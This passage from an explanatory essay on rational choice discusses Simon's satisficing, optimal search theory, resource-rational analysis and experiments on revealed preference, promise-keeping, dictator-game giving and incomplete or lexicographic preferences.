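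The assumption that people choose the best option is less useful when nobody can find it. A travelling salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes to compare. At a billion routes a second, this would take nearly two years, and with 25 cities it would take about ten million. A shortest route exists, but telling the salesman to take it doesn't help him. He needs a method that finds a fairly short route before he has to leave. Simon thought computers would never find the optimum for large problems of this type, but mathematicians have since found shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities, using methods that rule out most routes without examining them. These methods let people solve more problems exactly, but they also support Simon's claim that what it is rational to do depends on the procedures available.

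Sometimes it is hard to say what the best choice would even be. If only two firms sell cement, the most profitable amount for each to produce depends on what the other produces. The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot pointed this out more than a century before Simon wrote, and proposed that each firm takes the other's output as fixed. Simon calls the problem "the permanent and ineradicable scandal of economic theory", because every solution depends on an assumption about how firms make up their minds. Many economists would reply that game theory has solved it by looking for an equilibrium, where neither firm can gain by changing only its own output. But a game can have several equilibria, and the firms still need a way to arrive at the same one.

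Simon admits that if economists took account of the procedures people use to choose, they could no longer predict choices by reasoning alone. They would have to find out what information people have, how they picture the problem and which methods they know. He expects the resulting theory to look more like molecular biology, with its long catalogue of mechanisms, than like the laws of motion.

### Programs that settle for good enough

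Simon offered his model for machines as well as people. At the end of the 1955 paper, he suggests that definitions of approximate rationality might help engineers design computers that do better at the parts of intelligence in which "present computers are moronic". He and the computer scientist Allen Newell soon built the Logic Theorist, which the biographical chapter *Allen Newell* describes as the first working AI program. It proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics. It used rules of thumb to decide which steps were worth trying, because there were far too many possible steps to try them all. According to an editor's note to a 2010 reprint of the 1955 paper, Simon presented this work at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, and predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work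 within twenty years.

Simon saw a close connection between these programs and his theory of choice. A manager who wants help from a computer can simplify the problem until the machine can find the best answer, or keep more of the detail and accept an answer that is good enough. Simon had taken the first approach when he worked on a method for deciding how much a factory should produce each month. He and his colleagues assumed costs followed a quadratic curve, which made the best decision easy to compute and meant the factory needed to forecast only average sales, not the whole range of possible sales. They didn't believe real costs followed such a curve exactly, but they expected the best decision in the model to be a good one in the factory.

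The AI programs that Simon describes in *The Sciences of the Artificial* take the second approach. They use a more realistic description of the problem, search it selectively, and stop when they find a satisfactory solution. He says they can schedule factories that are too complicated for the optimising methods of the time, even when those methods are run on the largest computers. He counts both approaches as satisficing because neither finds the best option in the real world. He thinks the “better” approach depends on the problem.

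## Is satisficing just maximising with the costs counted?

People may stop searching once they find something good enough because further searching isn't worth the trouble. They then look like maximisers who count that trouble as a cost. Jonathan Bendor calls this reply to Simon the "hallway syllogism", as Callebaut (2007) reports in *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution*. The argument is that bounded rationality amounts to satisficing, and satisficing is a theory of search that allows for the cost of thinking, so bounded rationality is a small adjustment to the theory of optimal search. Bendor and Callebaut both reject this argument.

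### Searching until it stops paying

Economists' usual theory of search began with Stigler's *The Economics of Information* (1961). In February 1959, Chicago dealers were quoting from $2,350 to $2,515 for the same model of Chevrolet. A buyer could save money by visiting more dealers, but every visit takes time, and each one saves less on average than the one before. Stigler's rule is to keep searching until the cost of another visit equals the saving expected from it.

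In his example, half the sellers ask $2 and half ask $3. The lowest price a buyer can expect to find is $2.50 after visiting one seller, $2.25 after two, $2.125 after three and $2.0625 after four. If each extra visit costs Nora 10 cents, she should visit three sellers, because the third saves her 12.5 cents and the fourth would save only 6.25. If she were buying ten units, the savings would be ten times as large and she should visit six sellers.

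Nora can do better by deciding after each visit whether to make another. If a seller asks $2, she should stop, since nobody charges less. If she has found only $3 prices, another visit costs 10 cents and has an even chance of saving her a dollar, so it saves 50 cents on average. She should therefore go on until she finds $2, which takes one extra visit on average. Her total cost for one item then averages $2.10, compared with about $2.33 if she always visits three sellers.

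"Accept $2 and refuse $3" is the kind of rule that Simon's satisficer follows. The hallway syllogism is right that an optimal searcher can behave this way too, and Simon's own calculation for the house seller had the same form. But the optimal searcher calculates her standard from the prices and the cost of a visit, whereas Simon's satisficer gets hers from experience and adjusts it as she goes.

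### The cost of working out the cost

Simon replied that Stigler's searcher has to estimate the costs and returns of searching, in a situation already too complicated for finding the best option directly. Counting the costs gives the searcher more to compute. Stigler accepts part of this, saying that a buyer in a wholly new market has no idea how much prices vary, and so no idea how much searching would be rational. He supposes that such a buyer would estimate the variation while searching, and leaves that problem to others.

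Stigler thinks buyers usually know roughly how much prices vary. That is plausible for weekly shopping, but less so for a job search. To apply his rule, Nora would need to know how likely the next advertisement is to offer something better and how many dollars a more interesting job is worth to her, whereas Simon's satisficer needs neither figure.

Counting the time spent deciding also leads to a regress. Suppose Nora spends five minutes working out how many shops to visit. She should first have worked out whether that calculation was worth five minutes, which would have taken time as well. Callebaut quotes Sidney Winter's objection from 1964 that treating satisficing as optimal search will "push the crucial problem back a stage". Jon Elster concluded in 1979 that calculation must eventually stop at a choice that no further calculation supports. The regress would be harmless if the remaining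 error shrank towards zero at each stage, but Callebaut says no defender of optimisation has shown how to prove that it does.

This is a good argument against the idea that people reach the best decision by calculating everything, including how much to calculate, but it doesn't show that they end up with the wrong habits. Years of shopping may have taught Nora to visit about the right number of shops, even if she has never thought about the cost of a visit.

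### Does it matter how people decide?

The economist Milton Friedman had already defended maximising models along these lines in 1953. He argued that economists should judge a theory by whether its predictions are accurate enough for their purpose, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. An expert billiard player makes shots as if he had solved the equations of motion, though he may not know them. Firms likewise behave as if they maximised their returns, because those whose habits lose money tend to go out of business. If Friedman is right, the regress doesn't matter, because the theory doesn't require anyone to do the calculation.

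Simon answered that this would be a fair defence if economists could observe only whole markets. "But we do have microscopes", he said, meaning that researchers can watch individuals make decisions, even second by second. A theory of choice also makes predictions about those individuals, and these can be wrong. He also turned one of Friedman's examples against him. Physicists can ignore air resistance when a heavy ball falls from a roof because it makes almost no difference, but they can't use the same law for a ball sinking in molasses. The assumption of no resistance works only where it is nearly true. Simon added that economists seem content to satisfice when they choose their own theories, even those who insist that businessmen maximise.

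Competition between firms supports Friedman less than it may seem to, because it removes only firms that do worse than their rivals. A firm that settles for good enough can survive for a long time among others that do the same.

The maximising model's success in predicting how whole markets behave is also weaker evidence for it than it seems. People generally buy less of something when its price rises, as the model predicts. But Gary Becker, who Simon says is no "hostile witness" against the classical theory, pointed out in 1962 that many other ways of choosing have the same result. Suppose shoppers each divide $20 between apples and bread at random. On average they spend $10 on apples, which buys 20 apples at 50 cents each but 10 at a dollar. So shoppers with no preferences would also buy fewer apples when the price went up.

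The two theories sometimes make different predictions. Callebaut cites Bendor's comparison of noughts and crosses with chess. Game theorists who ignore mental limits put both games in the same class, since both are finite and neither player has hidden information. Noughts and crosses is so easy that mental limits hardly matter, and both theories predict that two competent adults will draw. In chess, a theory that accounts for those limits can predict who will win from the difference in skill between a novice and an expert, which wouldn't exist if both players could always find the best move.

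### Testing the stopping point

It is harder to tell a satisficer from an optimal searcher, because both may stop at the first option that meets some standard. Dean (2017) points out in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* that choices alone can't even test satisficing, because if someone picks a poor option, we can always suppose they hadn't yet looked at the better ones. With a record of the search, we can check whether people choose the last option they looked at (unless they looked at them all), and whether the value of the best option seen so far predicts when they stop.

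Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, found a way to record part of the search. They showed students lists of 10, 20 or 40 prizes, each written out in words as a sum with three or seven additions and subtractions. The students could change their selection as often as they liked, and the instructions showed them how the prizes were distributed. In the basic version, 22 students made 657 choices. They missed the best prize almost 38% of the time overall, and 65% of the time when the list had 40 prizes with seven operations each.

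An optimal searcher in this version would use a fixed standard *u* that satisfies

∫ᵤ^∞ (*z* − *u*) d*F*(*z*) = *c*,

where *F* is the distribution of prizes and *c* is the cost of working out one more. The left side is the average amount by which the next prize will beat the standard, counting zero if it falls short. The length of the list doesn't appear in the equation, so it should make no difference to the standard. Harder sums raise *c* and should lower it.

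The students did use lower standards for harder sums. But with the easy sums, Caplin and colleagues estimated a standard of $10.05 for lists of 10 prizes, $11.73 for lists of 20 and $16.38 for lists of 40. If the students were optimal searchers who cared only about their average winnings, these figures imply that working out one easy sum cost them about 32 cents when the list had 10 prizes and about 6 cents when it had 40. It is hard to see why the same kind of sum should cost about a fifth as much in the longer list.

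In another version, with 76 students, the computer recorded each student's selection at a random moment within two minutes. The longer a student searched, the less likely a better find was to count, so an optimal searcher would have lowered their standard as time passed. Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that the students did this. They suggest that people may be satisficing for Simon's original reason, using a rule of thumb that works fairly well in many settings instead of working out the best rule for each one. Their estimates assume that all students facing the same kind of list had the same standard, so differences between students may explain some of the rise with longer lists.

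Other evidence is mixed. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eye movements as they chose under time pressure. People were good at picking the best of the items they had seen, and their rule for when to stop looking combined features of optimal search and satisficing.

### A businessman who would settle for a million

Sen treats satisficing as a form of maximising without mentioning search costs. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, he considers a businessman who would be content with a profit of either $1 million or $1.01 million. On Sen's reading, the businessman has not ranked the two as goals, so both are maximal though neither is optimal. He is therefore maximising in Sen's broad sense when he settles for $1 million.

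This lets Sen explain why the businessman passes up the extra $10,000 without inventing a cost. He can say that the goal the businessman set himself was never that precise, whereas a search theorist has to say that getting the money would have been too much trouble.

The same choice has a different interpretation in Simon's simplest model. Both profits are satisfactory, so both have a value of 1. The businessman is therefore indifferent between them and either is optimal, which means he is maximising a very coarse utility function. But if he were offered two cheques, he would probably take the larger one, which suggests that he neither regards them as equal nor finds them impossible to rank. He more likely had only one option in front of him and didn't look for another.

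Sen's account doesn't explain that kind of stopping, because it is a theory of maximal choice from a known menu. Nora took the archive job without ever seeing the advertisement for the better one at the museum. The theory doesn't cover the order in which she found the jobs or why she stopped looking.

### Making the best use of a limited mind

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose a more ambitious version of the idea that satisficing is optimal once we count the costs. They try to understand human thinking as the best use of limited computing resources. The researcher, not the person, does the optimising. The researcher lists the procedures *H* that a mind with certain limits could carry out, estimates what each one achieves and what it costs in time and effort, and looks for

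*h*\* = the *h* in *H* with the highest E[*u*(result of *h*) − cost(*h*)],

where E means the average over the situations in which the person uses the procedure.

Suppose Nora needs a new broadband contract. Taking the first offer would be worth $40 to her on average and take no effort. Satisficing, by stopping at the first offer below $30 a month, would be worth $60 but take effort she values at $5. Comparing every offer would be worth $70 but take effort she values at $25. The net values are $40, $55 and $45, so satisficing is the best of the three. If a comparison website cut the effort of comparing every offer to $5, the net value of doing so would rise to $65, and she should do that instead.

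*Resource-rational analysis* treats the mind's limits as part of the problem it solves. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), a paper on reasoning in language models, accordingly describes bounded rationality as optimality under constraints rather than a departure from optimality. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) includes the cost of thinking in the agent's utility function. Giarlotta and Petralia observe that doing this leads back to the standard maximisation problem.

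The regress is less of a problem here than it was for Stigler's searcher, because evolution or long practice may have given Nora a good procedure that she never had to calculate. The problem returns if we assume she chooses the best procedure afresh each time. Lieder and Griffiths don't expect people's shortcuts to be perfectly resource-rational, but they say their models can reconcile people's impressive mental skills with their apparent irrationality.

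One worry is that researchers have a lot of freedom in choosing the procedures and the costs. If Nora compared every offer without a website, a researcher could conclude that comparing takes her less effort than it seemed. This would be a real explanation if the lower effort also predicted how she shops for insurance. Otherwise it would be no better than explaining each vote by assuming a sense of duty just strong enough to produce it.

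### When the simple rule is better even if thinking is free

In the broadband example, the simple rule is better because it saves effort. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks saving effort is only part of the value of simple rules. He calls a rule ecologically rational if it fits the environment in which people use it, and he argues that such a rule can give better results than a more complex method, even without counting the effort saved. Callebaut, who agrees with him, cites Simon's comparison of rationality to a pair of scissors, in which one blade is the mind's limits and the other is the structure of the task.

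Suppose Nora can invest in two funds whose returns vary independently. Both have the same average return and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, but she doesn't know this. The simple rule is to split her money equally. A more elaborate method estimates each fund's average from the last five years and puts everything in the fund with the higher estimate. Any difference it finds is luck, so it doesn't raise her average return, and her returns would have a standard deviation of 10 points instead of the 7.1 she would get by splitting. The elaborate method does worse even if a computer runs it for free. If one fund were much better and she had a century of records, the elaborate method would probably do better.

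A statistician could rightly object that the elaborate method was a bad one, and that proper optimisation would have allowed for how little five years of data can show. But making that allowance requires some idea of how different the funds are likely to be, which Nora may not have. Callebaut also reports a suggestion by Ralph Hertwig and Peter Todd that mental limits may have evolved because useful simple rules depend on them, whereas the usual account is that the rules evolved to cope with the limits.

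Gigerenzer goes further and claims that optimisation is computationally intractable in most natural situations, for both brains and machines. A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no computer could solve large cases in a practical amount of time. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) separates the question of what a procedure can compute from the more common question of how someone with limited resources should best depart from perfect rationality. It cites a 2022 result by Camara about menus made up of many smaller choices, which shows that maximising can become tractable again if the parts are separable.

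For example, if a shop has 40 items that Nora can either buy or leave, she has about 1.1 trillion possible baskets to choose from. If the value of each item doesn't depend on the others, she can find the best basket by making 40 separate decisions. But pasta is worth more with sauce, and a second dessert is worth less than the first. If items can affect one another's value in any pattern, no known method always finds the best basket quickly as the list grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists. People often decide on purchases one at a time, which economists call narrow bracketing, and Camara's result offers a computational reason for it.

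Intractability is a bigger problem for Friedman than the regress is. Training and habit are methods too, so if no quick method always finds the best basket, they won't always find it either. But intractability results concern the hardest cases of a general problem. Nora's actual shopping list may be easy, so Gigerenzer's claim about *most* natural situations needs evidence about the problems people face. Intractability is also a problem for resource rationality, since finding the best procedure for a limited mind can itself be intractable.

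### Words and facts

Part of the disagreement is about words. If "cost" means whatever made someone stop searching, every satisficer is a maximiser, and no observation could show otherwise. Whether Sen's businessman is a maximiser also depends on how the word is defined. Simon and his co-author John Muth disagreed in a similar way about the quadratic costs in their factory model. Simon regarded them as a simplification that gave good enough decisions, while Muth took the same special case as a model of how rational people handle uncertainty.

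Empirical research is needed to establish whether people's standards match the ones that search theory recommends, and how often simple rules outperform complex ones outside the laboratory. Simon conceded that people who keep adjusting their aspirations might eventually choose just as an optimal searcher would, with the costs of search included. The two theories would then be easiest to tell apart just after conditions change. If every seller raises the price from $2 to $3, a buyer who knows the new prices will accept $3 at once. A satisficer who is used to paying $2 will keep looking, and if she makes ten more visits at 10 cents each before lowering her standard, she will have spent an extra dollar on the search.

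## What have experiments found?

Nora's choices are invented, so they can show that an objection makes sense but not how often real people choose as she does. Researchers have tried to find out by watching people divide money with strangers, keep or break promises, and rank gambles. A defender of the standard model can fit almost any of the results by adding something to the utility function, as with the value Nora places on voting. The addition is more useful if it predicts behaviour that the experiment hasn't already shown.

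### Generosity that fits a utility function

Some of the best evidence for the model comes from experiments in which people give money away. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) asked 176 economics students to play a version of the dictator game, in which one person decides how to split some money and the other has no say. Each student divided tokens with an anonymous partner. A student might have 60 tokens worth 10 cents each if she kept them and 20 cents each if she passed them on. In another decision these values would be reversed. Each student made either eight or eleven such decisions, and the experimenters paid out one of the decisions, chosen at random.

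GARP, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, extends WARP to chains of choices and allows for ties. If a student's choices satisfy it, some utility function over her own and her partner's earnings fits all of them. Suppose she divides 60 tokens twice. The first time, each token is worth 10 cents to her and 20 cents to her partner. She keeps 50, so she gets $5 and her partner gets $2. The second time, each token is worth 20 cents to her and 10 cents to her partner. She keeps 10, so she gets $2 and her partner gets $5. Both times, she could have produced the other split with 45 tokens and used the remaining 15 to give both people more money, so no utility function that rises with both people's earnings fits both choices.

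Economists measure the size of a contradiction by how far they would have to shrink the budgets to remove it. Here they would have to shrink both to 45/60 of their size, so her consistency score is 0.75. A perfectly consistent person scores 1.

Only 18 of the 176 students violated any of the axioms, and only three scored below 0.95. The students probably didn't pass by luck, because when Andreoni and Miller simulated people choosing at random, 78% of the simulated people failed with eight decisions and 95% with eleven. The students also differed widely. Forty kept everything, 25 always equalised the earnings, and 11 gave the tokens to whoever would earn more from them.

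Economists can therefore describe a good deal of generosity with an ordinary utility function, and they can use that function to predict behaviour in other experiments. Andreoni and Miller used the utility functions they had estimated to predict how often strangers cooperated in an earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment. They predicted between 6% and 22%, and the actual figure was 20%. That range is wide, but the purely selfish model predicts no cooperation.

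A student who enjoys her partner's good fortune and one who thinks sharing is a duty could divide every set of tokens identically, so the results don't show whether people gave out of sympathy or commitment (acting for a reason other than one's own expected well-being). Andreoni and Miller also kept the setting the same throughout. They accept that people probably care about more than the final allocation of money, and that theories may need to include the context of the game.

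### Less consistency about risk

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested a much broader group of 1,182 adults from a representative panel of the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person divided points between two accounts 25 times, knowing that only one account would pay out and that both were equally likely to be chosen. Points in one account usually cost more than points in the other. The average consistency score was 0.881. Younger, richer and better-educated people scored higher, with a gap of about five percentage points between young and old.

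In the version published in 2014, Choi and colleagues also report that households had 15–19% more wealth for each standard deviation increase in consistency score. The link remained about as strong when they allowed for other likely influences on wealth. This supports the idea that the scores measure a general ability to make decisions, though it doesn't prove that consistency makes people wealthy.

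People can choose consistently and still choose badly. Someone who puts every point in the left-hand account scores a perfect 1, even though she could often have bought more points at the same odds in the right-hand one. When Choi and colleagues also counted such choices as errors, the average score fell to 0.733.

Students did better in a more demanding experiment, but few were perfect. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, gave 168 students at two Californian universities 50 decisions with three accounts. Only 27 students were perfectly consistent. The proportion who scored above 0.95 depended on how much the researchers required:

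| Requirement | Students scoring above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Choices fit some utility function | 63% |
| The function never favours worse prizes at the same odds | 28% |
| The function is an expected utility | 16% |

Most economists who have tried to improve on expected utility have dropped the independence axiom, which Dr Chang violated by tossing a coin, and kept the more basic requirements. For 85% of the students, violations of those requirements were larger than any further violations of expected utility. So the best-known alternatives could improve only slightly on expected utility for these students.

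The third account also makes it possible to violate GARP without violating WARP, as someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can do. Every student who violated GARP also violated WARP, so a complete but intransitive ranking can't explain their choices, though mistakes or incomplete preferences could.

A defender would say that most of these people were maximising a utility function but made small mistakes. That seems right for a student who scores 0.97. But the defender makes a new prediction only by also saying when people will make fewer mistakes, for example when the stakes are higher. Otherwise, "mistake" just means any choice that the utility function doesn't fit.

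### Promises to strangers

To test for commitment, experimenters need people to act against their own interest for a reason the experiment can isolate. Promises are useful for this, but people have at least two reasons to keep them. Nora might think she ought to keep her word, or she might not want to disappoint someone who is counting on her. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) designed an experiment to separate these two reasons.

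Vanberg had 192 students in Jena chat in pairs by computer, without knowing which of them would later make a decision. The decider could keep €14 and leave the partner with nothing, or take €10 and give the partner a five-in-six chance of €12. Most students promised to take the €10. Vanberg then gave half of the deciders a new partner from another pair. The deciders knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier conversation, but the partners didn't know whether they had been switched. A new partner who had received a promise from somebody else would therefore expect as much as the original partner.

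Vanberg also asked the deciders how strongly they thought their partner expected them to cooperate, on a scale from 0 to 1. The results for deciders who had made a promise were as follows:

| Partner | Expectation the decider attributed to the partner | Deciders who cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| The person she had promised | 0.80 | 73% |
| A new partner with someone else's promise | 0.76 | 54% |
| A new partner with no promise | 0.62 | 52% |

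Whether a participant had made the promise herself mattered a great deal, but whether her partner expected cooperation because of someone else's promise made almost no difference. The 19-point gap between the top two rows was in the same direction in all six sessions.

A defender of utility maximisation can add a dislike of breaking one's word to the utility function. Together with any generosity, this dislike has to outweigh the €4 that a decider gives up by cooperating. The addition yields new predictions. Fewer people should keep their promises if cooperating means giving up €8, and those who hate breaking their word should avoid promising when they expect to be tempted.

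But the experiment doesn't show whether people kept their promises out of duty or to avoid a bad feeling. Vanberg points out that his deciders may have done so to avoid guilt. To meet Sen's broader definition of commitment, they would have to keep their word even if they could take a pill to prevent the guilt, which the experiment didn't test.

Later experiments have given mixed results. In 2019, 226 students in Rome played a related game in which only one member of each pair could send a message. Those who had made a promise cooperated 74% of the time with the person they had promised and 70% of the time with a new partner who had received someone else's promise, a difference that could easily be chance. They cooperated 59% of the time with new partners who had received no promise. The partner's expectations therefore seem to have mattered and the decider's own promise didn't, which is the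 opposite of Vanberg's result. Largely the same researchers had earlier repeated Vanberg's game, varying the chance of a switch, and had confirmed his findings. They suggest that two people who exchange promises feel bound by something like an agreement, whereas a one-sided promise mainly raises expectations. Schwartz, Spires and Young, in *Why do people keep their promises?*, found no support for the idea that people keep promises that never reach the other person, so if people do feel bound by their word, the obligation seems to be to the person who received it.

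People also keep promises outside laboratories, whatever their motive. *Promises on the go* (2023) describes experiments at a cafeteria, where researchers gave German students €4. Of those who had promised to pay back at least half, 63% did so, although they had no foreseeable consequences to fear. In a group that simply chose whether to return some of the money, 22% did. In a second experiment, people were about as likely to pay when the researchers left out the word "promise" (52%) as when they used it (54%), so the commitment probably matters more than the word. *Why a Simple Promise Makes People More Honest* (Urban, 2025) reports on three further experiments with 7,200 people, in which voluntary, unenforceable promises significantly reduced lying.

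### Giving less when taking is possible

In the usual dictator game, the least generous option is to give nothing. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, studied nearly 200 dictators and let some of them take money from the other player as well as give it. Far fewer people gave anything when taking was possible. Nicholas Bardsley reported the same pattern in 2008, and later experimenters have replicated it.

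A fall in giving doesn't prove menu dependence, though this result looks like it. Suppose ten people can either give $1 or do nothing, and six give. Ten similar people can also take $1. Anyone who would give when taking isn't an option prefers giving to doing nothing. If her ranking of final payoffs is fixed, she will still either give $1 or take $1 from the larger menu, so the number who do nothing can't rise above four. A fixed ranking could therefore explain the fall in giving if all the missing givers became takers, but if seven people did nothing, some people's rankings must have changed with the menu.

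These people would have a strange ranking, though, with taking $1 first, giving $1 second and doing nothing last. The utility functions that Andreoni and Miller fitted to their students' choices don't allow this, because they imply that someone who prefers giving $1 to giving nothing also prefers giving nothing to taking $1. And in one of the replications, the proportion of people who made the most selfish choice available was no higher when they could take, so the people who stopped giving weren't simply taking as much as they could.

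One explanation is that people want to feel, or seem, generous. Giving a stranger nothing looks mean when the only alternative is to give something, but fairly decent when one could have taken the stranger's money. A utility function can represent this motive if it depends on what people do as well as on what everyone ends up with. Sen's critics proposed the same kind of redescription for the last mango.

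A utility function that includes a dislike of taking makes a new prediction. Suppose a dictator has $10 and can give any of it to a partner who has nothing. In a second game, the partner has the $10 and the dictator can take any of it. The possible final splits are identical, but to finish with $8 the dictator must give $2 in the first game and take $8 in the second. If people dislike taking, partners should end up with more in the second game. Experimenters who varied the taking options while keeping the final splits the same found that partners tended to earn more when the dictator had to take more to reach a given split. A dislike of taking can explain this result, but a utility function defined only over final payoffs can't.

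Another explanation is that the available options themselves convey information, as the offer of cocaine did when Nora was invited to tea. A dictator who is allowed to take the other player's money might conclude that the experimenter regards all of it as the dictator's. The effect may also depend on whether recipients chose to take part. When experimenters gave them that choice, adding the option to take seemed to have a negligible effect on giving, though the experimenters describe this evidence as preliminary. A defender of utility maximisation who explains the original result by a dislike of seeming mean now has to explain why it matters so much that the recipient volunteered.

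### Stopping before the best option

The experiments on satisficing record how people search as well as what they choose. Caplin and colleagues gave students lists of prizes written as sums. Most of the students examined the prizes one after another and stopped when they found one above some standard. This behaviour fits Simon's model well. It also fits optimal search, except that the students' standards rose with the length of the list, and under optimal search they would have stayed the same.

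A defender of utility maximisation could reply that each sum felt less tiresome in a longer list. This could be tested by offering students a fixed payment for each extra sum. If the reply is right, they should accept a much lower rate when the list is long. If they demanded the same rate for both lists, the defender would be assuming that the sums felt less tiresome only to rescue the theory.

Simon admitted that he had no theory of which options people will look at first. Caplin and colleagues found that the order of search changed systematically with the decision environment. In the eye-tracking experiment by Reutskaja and colleagues, people's first glances did not depend on how much they liked the items, but people looked at some regions of the display more often than others, and this biased what they chose. A shop could therefore sell more of a product by moving it, without changing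 its price or anyone's tastes. A maximiser with search costs might behave in the same way if some places were easier to look at. Both Simon's theory and maximisation with search costs therefore need a description of the display to predict what people will choose.

### Options that people cannot rank

Incomplete preferences are hard to observe because people in experiments usually have to choose something. If someone can't rank two gambles but has to pick one, the choice looks like a preference. Experimenters have therefore let people avoid choosing, or looked for patterns of choice that no complete ranking could produce.

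Someone may be unable to rank two options because they are unsure of the probabilities. Suppose a bet pays Nora $10 if it rains tomorrow, and she thinks the chance of rain is somewhere between 40% and 60%. A lottery ticket pays $10 with a chance of exactly 50%. The bet is better if the chance of rain is 60% and worse if it is 40%, so she may be unable to say which she prefers. Raising the ticket's chance to 52% may not settle the matter, because the chance of rain could still be higher or lower than that.

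Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, found that about half of their participants made choices that don't fit complete preferences combined with a weak form of the independence axiom. A defender of completeness could respond by dropping the axiom. But they also report that about half of the participants behaved as a model of incomplete preferences predicts, and that neither mistakes nor distorted probabilities could explain the pattern.

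Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let people say that they couldn't rank a pair of gambles. The researchers estimated each person's preferences from their rankings and based the payments on those estimates. About 40% of people said at least once that they couldn't rank a pair, though they did so infrequently. Being unable to rank a pair was about as common when the probabilities were known, which suggests that people were unsure more about what they wanted than about how likely the prizes were. When Nielsen and Rigotti made people choose, they saw more inconsistencies and preference reversals. If these indirect signs are counted, up to 98% of people showed some incompleteness. That figure is less certain than the 40%, because people can also contradict themselves through carelessness.

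*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) reports that most people who deferred some choices departed from utility maximisation mainly by putting off decisions, and much less by contradicting themselves when they did choose. A model with transitive but incomplete preferences described most of them better than the standard model of utility maximisation did.

Other results favour completeness, the assumption that people can compare any two options. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), 138 people chose from 50 menus of consumer goods and could pick several items from each. Most came close to maximising a utility function that ranked some items equally. In another experiment, people chose among four paid tasks, and allowing for incomplete preferences didn't explain any more of their choices. People may find it easier to rank familiar goods or simple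 tasks than gambles with unclear odds.

Defenders of utility maximisation have a good reply to some of this evidence. Someone who would rather let a coin decide between two gambles may have a complete ranking and like to spread her risks. Suppose Nora can choose between a bet that pays $10 if it rains and another that pays $10 if it doesn't. Tossing a coin between them gives her exactly a 50% chance of winning whatever the weather, which she may prefer to either bet alone. This explanation predicts that she won't choose to toss a coin between bets that win and lose together, because mixing them doesn't spread her risk.

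Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, developed a way to test which choices can be explained by broad classes of complete preferences, including preferences for this kind of hedging. They found that when people's choices didn't fit expected utility with personal probabilities, the more flexible models often couldn't explain them either, so the defender's richer theory rules out many of the choices people made. Some people randomised because they were indifferent and some because they were hedging, but others apparently couldn't rank the options.

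### Which objection has the best evidence?

The strongest evidence against the formal model concerns incomplete preferences, where a person cannot rank two options. Several different experimental designs point to them, and at least one experiment directly tested the most plausible alternative explanation. But the evidence is mainly about gambles, and in the experiment that let people say they could not rank a pair, they seldom said so. A utility function may still describe most of a person's choices well, as it did for most of the students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment.

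Several experimenters have found that people give less in dictator games when they can also take. The experiments with identical final splits show that outcomes alone don't determine what people do. But a utility function that includes a dislike of taking can explain much of this behaviour, and one prediction based on it has already proved correct.

Simon's claim that people stop searching when they find something good enough is well supported. The evidence that they do so without weighing whether further search is worthwhile is weaker, because much of it comes from how students' standards changed with the length of a list. Sen's idea of commitment is the hardest to test. People clearly keep promises to strangers even when it costs them money, which is enough to reject a model in which they care only about their own money. It is still unknown whether they do so from duty or to avoid guilt,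 and the experiment in Rome suggests that the answer may differ between a promise and an agreement.

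## Are tastes fixed and all of one kind?

Most experiments on choice last an hour or two, so researchers learn little from them about how people's tastes change over years. The American economist Thorstein Veblen thought these changes were what economists most needed to explain. In *Why Is Economics Not an Evolutionary Science?* (1898), he complained that economists pictured man as a "lightning calculator of pleasures and pains", a "homogeneous globule of desire" that outside forces push around but never alter. He saw people as creatures of habit whose goals change as they pursue them.

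Suppose Nora goes to a concert only because a friend has a spare ticket. She likes it enough to go again, buys a season ticket, and three years later turns down a better-paid job in a town with no orchestra. An economist who wrote down her utility function on the night of the first concert would not have predicted her refusal.

Veblen's complaint about pleasure no longer applies to the formal model, because economists now treat utility as a ranking and leave open the reasons for it. His complaint that they take people's goals as given is harder to answer. But he offers no theory that would predict Nora's next goal. He says only that we have to look closely at what people do to find out what they want.

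### Water before comfort

Veblen's word "homogeneous" points to a different problem, which the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen took up half a century later. In *Choice, Expectations and Measurability* (1954), he argued that human wants are of different kinds and that economists cannot reduce them to one. Bread can't save someone dying of thirst, and a palace is no substitute for food. According to Maneschi and Zamagni's *Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, 1906–1994*, he used the term "ordinalist fallacy" for the belief that people can measure whatever they can compare.

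A traveller in a desert might compare any two options by how much water they offer, and consider comfort only if the water is equal. She would prefer 2.1 litres and no tent to 2 litres and the best tent in the world. Economists call such preferences lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then, if the first letters match, by the second.

Her ranking is complete and transitive. Yet if the amount of water can vary continuously, no utility function represents it, as Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954:

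- For any amount of water, she prefers having it with a tent to having it without one. The two options therefore need different utility numbers, with a gap between them.
- Every option with 2 litres beats every option with 1.9 litres, so the gap for 2 litres must lie wholly above the gap for 1.9. The same goes for any other two amounts, so no two gaps overlap.
- Every gap contains at least one fraction. We could therefore match each amount of water with a fraction of its own.
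- But a continuous range contains more amounts than there are fractions, so this is impossible.

The proof works only if the amount of water can vary continuously. If water comes in whole litres, *w*, and we score comfort, *c*, from 0 to 9, then 10*w* + *c* represents her ranking. Two litres with the best tent scores 29, and three litres with no tent scores 30.

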